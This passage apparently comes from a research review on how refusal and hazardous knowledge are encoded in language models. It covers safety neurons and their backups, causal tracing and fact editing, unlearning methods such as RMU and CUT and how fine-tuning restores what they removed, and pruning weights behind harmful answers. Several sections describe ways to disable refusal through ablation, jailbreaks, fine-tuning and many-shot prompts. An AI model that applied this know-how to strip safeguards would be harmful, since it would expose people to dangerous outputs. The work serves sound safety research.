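In the two-head model, each head writes the same amount whether or not the other is present. Some real components change their output when another component is ablated, which researchers call *self-repair*. Suppose the second head normally writes 0, but writes 0.05 when the first head is ablated. Attribution gives the second head a score of zero, a probe finds nothing in its output, and ablating it alone has no effect. Ablating the first head doesn't stop refusal either, because the second head then triggers the MLP layer. To detect the second head's role, an experimenter has to ablate the first head and then search again.

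*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two forms of self-repair in a task where a language model completes a sentence with the right name. When three heads that supply the name were ablated, backup heads that had contributed little began to contribute. Heads that normally suppress the correct name also suppressed it less, and two of them accounted for 39% of the repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair on ordinary text across model sizes and families, including in many heads in later layers. The repair was imperfect, so ablation usually left a small but noticeable effect. These results are about word prediction in general, and showing that refusal has backups would require a separate experiment.

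Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a search in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They studied ten vision-language models (2 to 32 billion parameters), which accept images as well as text. Their broad definition of a neuron includes single values in an attention layer's output as well as values inside the MLP layers.

The search starts with probes that separate harmful requests the model refused from harmless requests it answered. This reduces about a million neurons to roughly 2,000 candidates. The researchers then take the 500 strongest and replace each one's activation with its average on harmless requests. They measure how much this lowers the probability that the reply to a harmful request begins like a refusal. A candidate counts as a safety neuron only if its effect is clearly larger than that of 300 comparison neurons from outside the candidate pool.

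To look for backups, they hold all the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and repeat the whole search, for three rounds in total. The table shows the results for four of the models, along with the fall in refusals after ablating all the neurons found. The refusal figures come from 200 text requests in a dataset the search did not use.

| Model | Neurons found in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Fall in refusals by keyword count (percentage points) | Fall in refusals by judge model (percentage points) |
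|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76, 22, 7 | 28.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34, 10, 4 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50, 55, 25 | 35.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64, 29, 30 | 23.5 | 2.0 |

Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the neurons eventually identified. In Gemma-4-31B, the third round found about as many neurons as the second, so a fourth would probably have found more.

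Li and colleagues interpret the neurons found in later rounds as backups that stronger neurons had masked. That is plausible, but some may have ranked too low to be tested in the first round. Each round tests only 500 candidates, so removing the confirmed neurons makes room for others, and retraining the probes changes the ranking. Repeating the search without disabling the first-round neurons would be a useful control. The paper also reports the effect on refusal only for all three rounds together, so we don't know how much the later neurons add.

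Even the full set leaves a lot of refusal unexplained in some models. On a larger collection of directly harmful requests, with and without images, ablating the full set reduced judged refusals from 93% to 6% in Qwen3-VL-2B, but only from 98% to 90% in Qwen3.5-9B.

In the five models whose layers the paper plots, the neurons for harmful text are concentrated in the middle MLP layers. This gives some support to the MLP view, because the search also covered attention outputs. But each value in an attention layer's output mixes the contributions of all the layer's heads, so the search could easily miss a head that matters as a unit.

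A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues looked for neurons that make the models refuse because of a harmful image. They found none in Gemma-4-31B, although it refused over 90% of the harmful images in the test, as counted by keywords. Its refusal may depend on many neurons that each have a small effect, or on parts of the model that the search did not cover.

### Where researchers measure refusal

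The answer also depends on where in the network the signal is measured. In the toy model with one head, the stream just before the MLP layer contains only the head's contribution of 0.05, so the head supplies 100% of the refusal signal. After the MLP layer, the head's share is 1.6%.

Two of the main studies differ in roughly this way. Siu and colleagues analyze a direction at layer 13, 14, 17 or 19, depending on the model, so they can only credit components before that layer. Weng and colleagues measure the effect on refusal words across the whole network, and find most of it in late layers. Attention can therefore supply the early distinction between harmful and harmless requests while MLP layers supply most of the late effect on refusal words.

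An early attention signal seems able to last long enough for this. In Mistral Small and Qwen3-4B, one attention layer 7 to 10 layers before the point of measurement contributed more to the refusal direction than many later components. Still, the two results describe a single process only if the late MLP layers respond to what attention wrote. Weng and colleagues' experiments restoring MLP outputs support this strongly in some models and weakly in Qwen3.5-9B.

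Attribution and ablation can disagree even at the same layer. The components that Siu and colleagues selected supplied only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction, but removing the direction from their outputs had 88% to 101% of the full effect on answers. An intervention stops refusal once it brings the signal below the level at which the model refuses, even if some of the signal remains. Components that supply the rest of the direction can therefore have high attribution scores even though stopping refusal doesn't require ablating them.

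### When the score and the answer disagree

Keyword counts can register a change of wording as a change of behavior. After the ablation in Gemma-4-31B, refusals fell by 23.5 points by keyword count but by only 2.0 points by the judge's labels. The judge counts warnings and generic non-answers as refusals, so most of the replies that lost their stock phrases must still have declined or avoided the request. The search method may contribute to this problem because it selects neurons by their effect on the first token of a refusal phrase, which favors neurons that control wording.

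The gap between the keyword and judged changes also varies with the prompts. On another set of 472 harmful requests, the two were almost equal in Gemma-4-31B. Whether the same neurons appear to control the refusal itself or only its phrasing can therefore depend on which prompts are used.

Ablation can also seem to remove refusal when it has only made the output incoherent. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three candidate refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B. Removing the direction averaged over the chain of thought eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Removing the direction from the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and removing the one from the last token of the chain of thought turned none. Without a check for coherence, removing the averaged direction would have looked like the most effective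 intervention.

How gibberish is scored could bias a comparison between attention and MLP layers. Siu and colleagues considered starting with no components to intervene on and adding them one at a time, and found that adding certain attention components tended to produce gibberish. A scorer that counts gibberish as compliance would make attention look too important. Zhou and colleagues count it as a failed attack, which would have the opposite effect.

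Finally, an intervention can change a model's probabilities without changing what it does. The toy model still refuses if its total refusal score falls by a third, from 3.05 to 2.00. In a real model, Phi-4-mini, Frank's gate head measurably affects the likelihood of a fixed answer but has almost no effect on the number of refusals. When Weng and colleagues restored MLP outputs, this had a statistically clear effect on the refusal-word score in 13 of 14 combinations of model, reasoning mode and patching direction. But the attention patch that the restoration was meant to counteract had changed more than five replies in 100 in only five of the 14.

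### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive test would treat attention and MLP components identically in the same models. Good choices would be Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, which Frank and Siu et al. have both studied, and Qwen3-8B, which Frank and Weng et al. have both studied. Researchers would replace each component's output with its output on a closely matched harmless prompt, always at the same token positions. They would start with single components, then move to groups, and repeat the search after each removal to find backups. The groups of attention heads and MLP neurons would need to be similar in depth and number of weights, and would be compared with random groups of the same size.

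A judge would sort the full replies into refusals, useful harmful answers, evasions and incoherent text, and people would check a sample without knowing which intervention produced each reply. Repeating the interventions on harmless requests, including some that only sound dangerous, would reveal any general damage to the model.

If refusal depends mainly on attention heads, removing a small group of heads should stop it, while removing a similar group of MLP neurons should not. If it depends mainly on MLP neurons, the reverse should hold. If many components of both kinds produce refusal together, removing a small group of either kind should only partly reduce it, and removing a larger mixed group should reduce it more than removing an equally large group of one kind.

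The toy model suggests that researchers might also find that removing either the heads or the MLP layer stops refusal equally well. They could then remove both heads while holding the MLP layer at its output from the harmful run. In the toy model, the total would be 3.00, and the model would refuse. Removing the MLP layer while keeping the heads would give 0.10, and the model would not refuse. Together, these results would identify the heads as the trigger and the MLP layer as the source of most of the output.

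Weng and colleagues came closest to this design when they compared restoring MLP outputs with restoring attention outputs at the same layers. But they compared the two only on refusal-word scores, and they judged written replies only for MLP restoration. An easy first step would be to judge the replies after attention restoration too.

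## Where harmful knowledge is stored and what unlearning reveals

Researchers mostly agree that MLP layers store much of what a transformer knows, even when they disagree about refusal. Most of the evidence concerns harmless facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. It shows fairly well which layers supply such facts when a model uses them, but it is weaker evidence that changing those layers would remove dangerous knowledge.

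### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave an influential account of how MLP layers could store information. Leaving out constant terms, they write an MLP layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the vector entering the layer, K and V are matrices of learned weights, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of K is a *key*, and the matching row of V is its *value*. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention heads. The layer compares x with every key. The better a key matches, the more of its value the layer adds to the output. This is the same weighted sum of neurons as in the search for safety neurons, where f(x · kᵢ) is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is the vector it writes. In one example, a key responds to text that describes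 a period of time and ends in "a", and its value promotes the word "while".

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer language model to find out what the keys respond to. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word. In layers 10 to 16 they were more often about meaning. For example, one key responded to text about television shows.

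The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed its key's best example up to 3.5% of the time. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but most values still failed to predict the next word. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value.

A "memory" in this sense links a pattern in the text to likely continuations, which is not quite the same as a fact. The study shows that MLP layers can work like lookup tables, but not that an individual fact, such as the location of the Space Needle, has its own entry. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* repeats this account five years later, in 2025, but calls knowledge retrieval only "one interpretation" of what the layer does.

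### Tracing one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) directly tested where a model stores facts, using a form of activation patching called *causal tracing*. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt while the researchers record its activations.
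2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. The model loses information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back a recorded activation at one layer and token. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that activation carried information the model needed.

If P is the probability of the right answer in each run, then

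total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a similar prompt in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.301, its indirect effect would be 0.300, or about a third of the total.

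Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

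As in the patching tests for refusal, an MLP layer could score well just by passing on an earlier component's output. To check this, the researchers restored the residual stream at the subject's name but held the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect. Holding attention outputs fixed caused no such change. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to process the early layers' information about the name before it can help produce the answer.

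From this, they propose that middle MLP layers identify the subject and add stored information about it to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Weng and colleagues describe a different order for refusal, where attention comes first and MLP layers write the output.

If MLP layers store facts, it should be possible to rewrite one there. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), also from Meng and colleagues, treats the second weight matrix W of one MLP layer as the store. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes the key k* that the layer computes for the name, finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes W so that k* now produces v*:

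Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text and helps limit damage to other facts. Λ is proportional to the difference between v* and the layer's old output for k*. In a test with 10,000 facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did so 99.6% of the time, so success on the edited prompt is not by itself evidence for any theory of storage.

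### The same pattern in newer models

*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tracing with 1,000 prompts on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. In each model, the MLP layers with large effects were next to each other. The experiment traced only MLP layers, so it doesn't show how they compare with attention.

Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) report a fuller replication in *Where Identity Lives*. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images, after fine-tuning it on profiles of individual people. They swapped a person's name or photograph for someone else's instead of adding noise. Restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect at the name tokens in layers 0 to 5 for names, and at the image tokens in layers 7 to 12 for photographs. The photograph peak is presumably later because the model first has to identify the face. Attention had its largest effect at the last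 token, in middle and late layers. This is close to the pattern in GPT-2 XL.

The researchers then tested whether the MLP layers store the facts or only process them. They copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the original, which had never seen the profiles, and measured how much more likely the right answers became. Copying only the MLP weights produced 79% of the gain from copying both the MLP and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights produced 58%.

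This is better evidence about storage than tracing is, because it moves the weights themselves. It also shows that attention matters considerably. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so their contributions overlap. As in Zong and colleagues' test, the MLP layers also had more weights to copy (two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, by Geva and colleagues' count). The model learned these facts through fine-tuning, which may have stored them in different places than pretraining would have.

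### Attention's part in recall

Even in the tracing results, recall depends on attention as well as MLP layers. After the MLP layers retrieve "Seattle" at the name, attention still has to move it to the end of the prompt. Disabling the attention heads that move it could therefore prevent a model from stating a fact that its MLP layers still store.

Attention may also help with the lookup. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied how three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters recall which sport an athlete plays. They found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how the model represented the sport. These heads might instead have a more basic role, such as combining the tokens of a name. The researchers followed earlier work in assuming that lookup happens mainly in the MLP layers. They left the heads out of their edits, so their results can't show how much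 the heads contribute.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

A more serious objection concerns whether tracing shows where to edit. Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit based on their average tracing results. If that reasoning is right, editing a particular fact should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact.

Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and then used ROME at each of those layers to insert a false answer. If p is the probability of the false answer, their main measure of success was

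rewrite score = (p after editing − p before editing) / (1 − p before editing)

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, a larger tracing effect correlated with a slightly lower rewrite score (−0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that there was little variation in success to explain. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. These high scores are still informative, because the edits worked even though tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that such methods normally edit. The researchers also tried four other versions of the task, including erasing a fact. Tracing helped to predict success only in the version they had designed to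 resemble tracing as closely as possible. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

An edit can probably succeed in the "wrong" layer because it only has to change the answer. A layer that never held the Seattle fact could still write a signal for "Paris" strong enough to override it. That may be good enough for correcting an outdated fact, but it is a problem for removing dangerous knowledge, since the original could still be in the weights.

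### From ordinary facts to hazardous knowledge

None of these experiments traced hazardous knowledge. Lin and colleagues present their method as a way to remove sensitive information that could lead to harmful answers, but they test it on standard datasets of ordinary facts. Ko and colleagues study personal details, such as where someone lives.

Some of the findings should carry over, since there is no obvious reason for a transformer to store the name of a toxin differently from the name of a city. But tracing suits facts with a subject, a relation and a short answer, and much of what would help an attacker doesn't have that form. A laboratory protocol, for example, has many steps, and troubleshooting one requires judgment as well as recall.

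The WMDP test of "hazardous knowledge" covers both facts and skills. In the version with 4,157 questions, 2,225 concern cybersecurity, and 1,090 of those ask the model to review assembly code, review program functions or dissect network packets. These 1,090 questions test skill at least as much as memory. Even if MLP layers retrieve facts about viruses, the ability to find a flaw in unfamiliar code could depend on many attention and MLP layers working together.

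A direct test would trace answers to hazardous questions through both kinds of component, or copy each kind of weight from a model that has the knowledge into one that lacks it. The closest evidence comes from unlearning, where researchers change selected weights and measure what the model can still answer. This evidence is limited because a model can give a wrong answer for several reasons.

### Editing the layers that look facts up

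*Mechanistic Unlearning*, published in October 2024, compares two ways of choosing which weights to change. Guo and colleagues divide recall into two stages. In *fact lookup*, MLP layers add information such as "basketball" to the tokens of an athlete's name. In *attribute extraction*, later attention heads and MLP layers move this information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer.

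Methods such as causal tracing choose components by their effect on the final answer, so they can favor the extraction stage. In the toy model of refusal, attribution similarly favored the MLP layer over the head that triggered it. The researchers expected edits to the extraction stage to fail when a question was asked in a new form, because other components could still use the knowledge in the residual stream.

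They tested this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The main dataset contained 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict the sport from the residual stream and looked for where accuracy rose quickly, which was in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models.

A second dataset, CounterFact, has too many possible answers for such probes, so the researchers identified the components that wrote the answer directly, then used path patching to find the MLP layers that supplied information to those components. For each dataset, they fine-tuned only the chosen weights, while training the model to keep its other facts and general language ability.

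In one task, the models had to unlearn the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often they still gave the correct sport, first with the prompt used in training and then in a multiple-choice question with four sports, where guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

| Weights trained | Correct sport, original prompt | Correct sport, multiple choice | Other athletes correct | MMLU |
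|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| The whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The results for attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching, show most clearly why unlearning should be tested with more than one prompt format. On the original prompt, the model seemed to have forgotten every basketball player, but when the format changed, it identified the right sport for more than three-quarters of them.

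Training the lookup layers worked much better, but training the whole model did nearly as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence against choosing components by their effect on the output than for choosing the lookup layers. The 11.0% score is also below chance. Because the right answer was always basketball, a model could score below chance by learning to avoid that option, even if it still had the information.

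### Relearning half of the facts

In another task, the researchers trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 chosen athletes. All the main methods did about equally well on the original prompts. Only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where they produced the new answer at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than the other methods did.

They then tried to reverse the edits. They split the chosen athletes into two halves, retrained the model on the true sports of one half, and tested it on the other. Learning one athlete's sport gives no information about another's, so if accuracy on the second half recovers, the retraining has probably repaired the model's access to facts it still held.

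Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after lookup edits. A model choosing at random among three sports would score about 33%. If these figures are plain accuracies, the lookup-edited models scored below chance, most likely because they were still giving the wrong answers from their training.

The headline comparison leaves out some of the test's limits. Training the whole model, all the MLP layers or even randomly chosen components gave results that the paper calls competitive with the lookup edits. The test was also informative for only one of the four editing tasks. When every athlete in a set played the same sport, retraining on half of them restored the answers for all the rest, as expected. On CounterFact, recovery was at most 7% for every method, so the test could hardly distinguish between them.

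Guo and colleagues also ran probes on the edited models. After edits based on output effects, probes could still read the original sport from early layers, in some cases almost perfectly. After lookup edits, they could read much less of it. This is partly because changing a late layer cannot affect the activations of earlier layers. But the difference also explains why late edits are fragile. The model still computes the original fact, so retraining only has to reconnect it to the output.

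These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit changed the answer. By that measure, the choice of components made little difference here either. The choice mattered when the questions changed form or someone tried to undo the edit, which are the conditions most relevant to dangerous knowledge.

### RMU and scrambled activations

The best-known method for unlearning hazardous knowledge, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), chooses its weights much less carefully. Li and colleagues introduced it with the WMDP test. It fine-tunes a model on a *forget set* of text about dangerous subjects and a *retain set* of ordinary writing. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an online analysis, describes the goal as scrambling the model's internal activations on hazardous text while keeping them the same on other text.

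Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss as

L = mean of ‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α × mean of ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer ℓ of the model being trained, and h₀ is the activation at the same layer of the original model. The first term pushes activations on texts x_F from the forget set toward c·u, where u is a random direction fixed throughout training and c sets the length of the target. The second term penalizes any change from the original activations on texts x_R from the retain set. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

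The first term does not refer to any particular fact or specify a wrong answer for the model to give. RMU also leaves most of the network unchanged. Li and colleagues found that updating layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ was enough, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the method as acting on a small window of MLP layers.

One version of the WMDP paper describes a close relative of RMU called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). Instead of a random direction, CUT uses the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at" a dangerous subject and "You are an expert at" it. The results were impressive by the standards of multiple-choice tests:

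| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Scores on dangerous subjects fell close to the 25% expected from chance, and the models kept most of their general knowledge. But they also lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the forget set.

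Two further tests seemed to show that the knowledge was gone. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to pick the right answers to WMDP questions from the model's activations after unlearning. The probes were only slightly more accurate than chance, so the researchers concluded that CUT does more than hide the information superficially. They also attacked Yi-34B with an automated search for text that gets past a model's safeguards. For one question from each subject, the search extracted the answer from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

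### Why scrambling is not erasure

Later work on RMU suggests a different explanation for such results. Dang and colleagues consider an idealized case in which training has fully succeeded, so that the activation for any hazardous token is c·u plus a small error ε. If g stands for all the layers after ℓ, and W for the matrix that converts the final vector into vocabulary scores, then

scores ≈ W · g(c·u + ε)

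The target c·u is the same for every hazardous text, so the later layers receive almost the same input whether the question is about anthrax or smallpox. That input no longer identifies which fact to retrieve, so the model becomes less confident and produces wrong or meaningless answers.

In the key-value account, the input no longer matches the key, but the value is still there. Suppose ℓ is 7 in a 32-layer model and the update covers layers 5, 6 and 7. Unlearning leaves every weight in the later layers unchanged, so any hazardous facts stored there remain, and an input that matches their keys could still retrieve them.

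Some of the facts may be in the layers that RMU does change. Guo and colleagues found that sports facts appear in layers 2 to 8 of models about this size, which overlaps with the window in this example. But the loss trains those layers to produce a random vector, which doesn't require removing the facts. The layers could learn to do this by detecting dangerous subjects and adding a large, meaningless signal to their normal output.

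This also weakens the evidence from probes and attacks. A probe reads activations, so it can't find a fact that remains in the weights if the scrambled input no longer brings it up. Automated attacks improve a prompt in small steps by calculating which changes would help, and Dang and colleagues argue that RMU makes those changes hard to calculate. An attack could then fail even though the knowledge is intact.

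The depth at which RMU works best also doesn't reveal where hazardous knowledge is stored. Dang and colleagues found that the original method becomes less effective in middle and later layers because training fails to bring activations to the target when they are longer than the target length c. When the researchers made c depend on the length of the activations, unlearning worked at most layers.

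Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that fine-tuning an RMU model on a little unrelated text restored most of its hazardous knowledge. This is the most direct evidence against erasure, since the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests why this is so easy. According to its analysis, RMU changes activations largely along the few directions in which they vary most, and further training can readily reverse such changes. The paper proposes a variant that removes those directions from the activation before calculating the forget loss, so that the loss acts only on the remaining ones. The variant would make the scrambling harder to undo, but it would not necessarily remove the facts, because the target is still a random vector.

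### Choosing what to edit and how to test it

Knowing which layers a model uses to look up facts helps with targeted unlearning, because restricting an edit to those layers can make it more robust across different kinds of question and do less damage elsewhere. Ko and colleagues used their tracing results to remove personal facts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Correct answers about the chosen people fell from 84% to 36%, compared with 60% when the same forgetting loss wasn't restricted to those layers. Correct answers about other people fell by about the same amount with both methods, from 83% to 75% and 74%. But the targeted method also trained the model to keep describing the photographs correctly, so its better results can't be attributed to the choice of layers alone.

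Good targeting still doesn't guarantee removal. Lin and colleagues tried to remove 1,000 facts at once from Llama-3.2-3B by editing the layers that tracing had picked out. On CounterFact, the average probability of the original answers fell from 22.1% to zero for the prompts used in the edit, and from 19.6% to 5.1% for rephrased prompts. On a set of ordinary questions and answers, the same method only reduced it from 33.8% to 25.3%.

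A low score on a single test is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the knowledge. A more convincing evaluation would also ask the questions in other forms and retrain the model on related facts that don't contain the answers. For hazardous knowledge, it would also have to include practical questions that the model answers in writing.

How much this matters depends on who controls the weights. If a company runs the model on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, keeping the knowledge out of reach of ordinary prompts may be enough. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT does not prevent the model from relearning what it was meant to forget.

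## Whether refusing, recognizing harm and producing harmful answers use different weights

Two studies suggest that a chat model's response to harmful requests involves more than a body of knowledge and a refusal mechanism in front of it, the two parts in the simplest reading of the unlearning results. A model can recognize that a request is harmful without refusing it, and it also needs some way to turn its knowledge into a usable answer. If these functions depend on different weights, it should be possible to damage one and leave the others working.

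### Recognition without refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* started from Zhao and colleagues' observation that models refused far fewer of the same harmful requests without the template tokens that normally follow the user's instruction. Refusal therefore seemed to form at those tokens, at least in some cases, after the model had read the whole request.

This fits their finding that activations at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, but activations at the end of the template cluster by whether the model refuses. They found this by comparing refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones with harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

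Zhao and colleagues note that both positions might encode harmfulness, and that the model might have misjudged the mismatched prompts by the end of the template. Their causal test, in which the model answers "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a prompt could cause harm, helps to rule this out. The most telling example, from their slides, is a request to make a bomb, for which the model normally answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No", as expected if that direction represents harm. Adding the refusal direction also changes the answer to "No", meaning that the request is harmless, which adding a direction that represented harm should not do. The refusal direction seems instead to push the model toward negative words, whatever the question.

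In Llama-2 the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. This low similarity is weaker evidence than the causal test, because Wollschläger and colleagues found that even perpendicular directions can affect each other in later layers.

The harmfulness signal often remains when refusal fails. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also barely changed the harmfulness signal. On persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, a detector based on this signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports detecting harmful intent from the activations of 12 models with a mean AUC of 0.98. These included base models and models with their refusals removed, so information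 about harmful intent doesn't seem to depend on safety training or working refusal. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model begins to answer.

All of these experiments concern activations. They can't show whether recognition and refusal depend on different weights, because the same weights can contribute to two directions.

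### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

In a pruning study published in April 2026, Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in a model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. They then scored every weight W in the original model by W · ∂L/∂W, averaged over those answers.

Setting W to zero changes L, the loss on the harmful answer, by about the negative of this score. Suppose a weight is 0.2 and its gradient is −0.5 (real values are usually far smaller). The score is −0.1, so removing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely, which means the weight supports harmful answers. If the gradient were +0.5, the score would be +0.1, and removing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. Wei and colleagues ignored the sign in their earlier pruning study, so they ranked both kinds of weight together.

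The second step protects ordinary abilities. Orgad and colleagues scored the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, because removing a weight that strongly affects ordinary answers in either direction is risky. Like Wei and colleagues, they pruned the weights that were in the top fraction q for harmful answers but not in the top fraction p for ordinary ones. They chose p and q on a validation set to keep both harmful answers and the loss of accuracy on trivia questions low.

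The final sets contained roughly 5 to 10 of every million weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, q was 0.004% of the weights, or 40 per million. If that model's final set contained at most 10 per million, the second step must have excluded at least three-quarters of the candidates. Most of the weights that best support harmful answers in that model would then also be important for ordinary answers, and the experiment tests only the rest.

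### How much harmful answers fell

The main tests used 150 harmful requests from a separate collection, covering malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. Orgad and colleagues bypassed refusal in several ways, by changing either the prompt or the model. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores before and after pruning for three of these methods. The long-prompt test used 400 requests from another collection.

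| Way around refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation with role-play instructions | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| Long prompts with many harmful examples | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

In Llama, pruning was least reliable against long prompts. With 16 harmful examples in the prompt, the pruned model scored slightly higher than the original (0.245 versus 0.218).

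The hardest test disabled refusal and supplied the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. On validation requests from the same collection as the pruning data, pruning reduced the scores by 82% in Llama, 95% in the smaller Qwen and 91% in the larger one, while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by at most 5 points. The results were weaker on the separate test requests, where Llama's score fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger Qwen still scored 0.46 after pruning. The selected weights matter for harmful answers, but these models can still produce many harmful answers without them.

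A pruned model that could still refuse often went back to refusing even when its reply had begun with a harmful answer. If refusal was disabled, the model often repeated itself or wrote nonsense. A low score here is therefore poor evidence of lost knowledge, as it is for RMU and related methods, which also produce gibberish on dangerous subjects. But the damage was selective, since the two smaller models' answers to trivia questions stayed about as coherent as before.

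Orgad and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the choice of weights mattered. In the first, they removed random weights, matching the original set in the number taken from each matrix and in the sizes of the weights. The level of harmful answers and the model's ordinary abilities did not change. This rules out the number of weights as the cause, but the control is weak because removing a few random weights from a model with billions rarely has any effect.

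In the second, more informative control, the researchers kept the selected weights and removed the next-ranked ones instead. Harmful answers fell again, but by less, and the difference was largest in the hardest test and in the Qwen models. The set of weights that support harmful answers therefore has no sharp boundary, although the highest-ranked ones matter most.

### Shared weights for different kinds of harm

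Orgad and colleagues found that pruning weights selected using one category of harm substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others. They tested this because malware and hate speech, for example, require different knowledge, so a model might use different weights to write about them. They removed prompts that belonged to both the category used to select weights and the one being measured, such as a request for malware that steals personal data.

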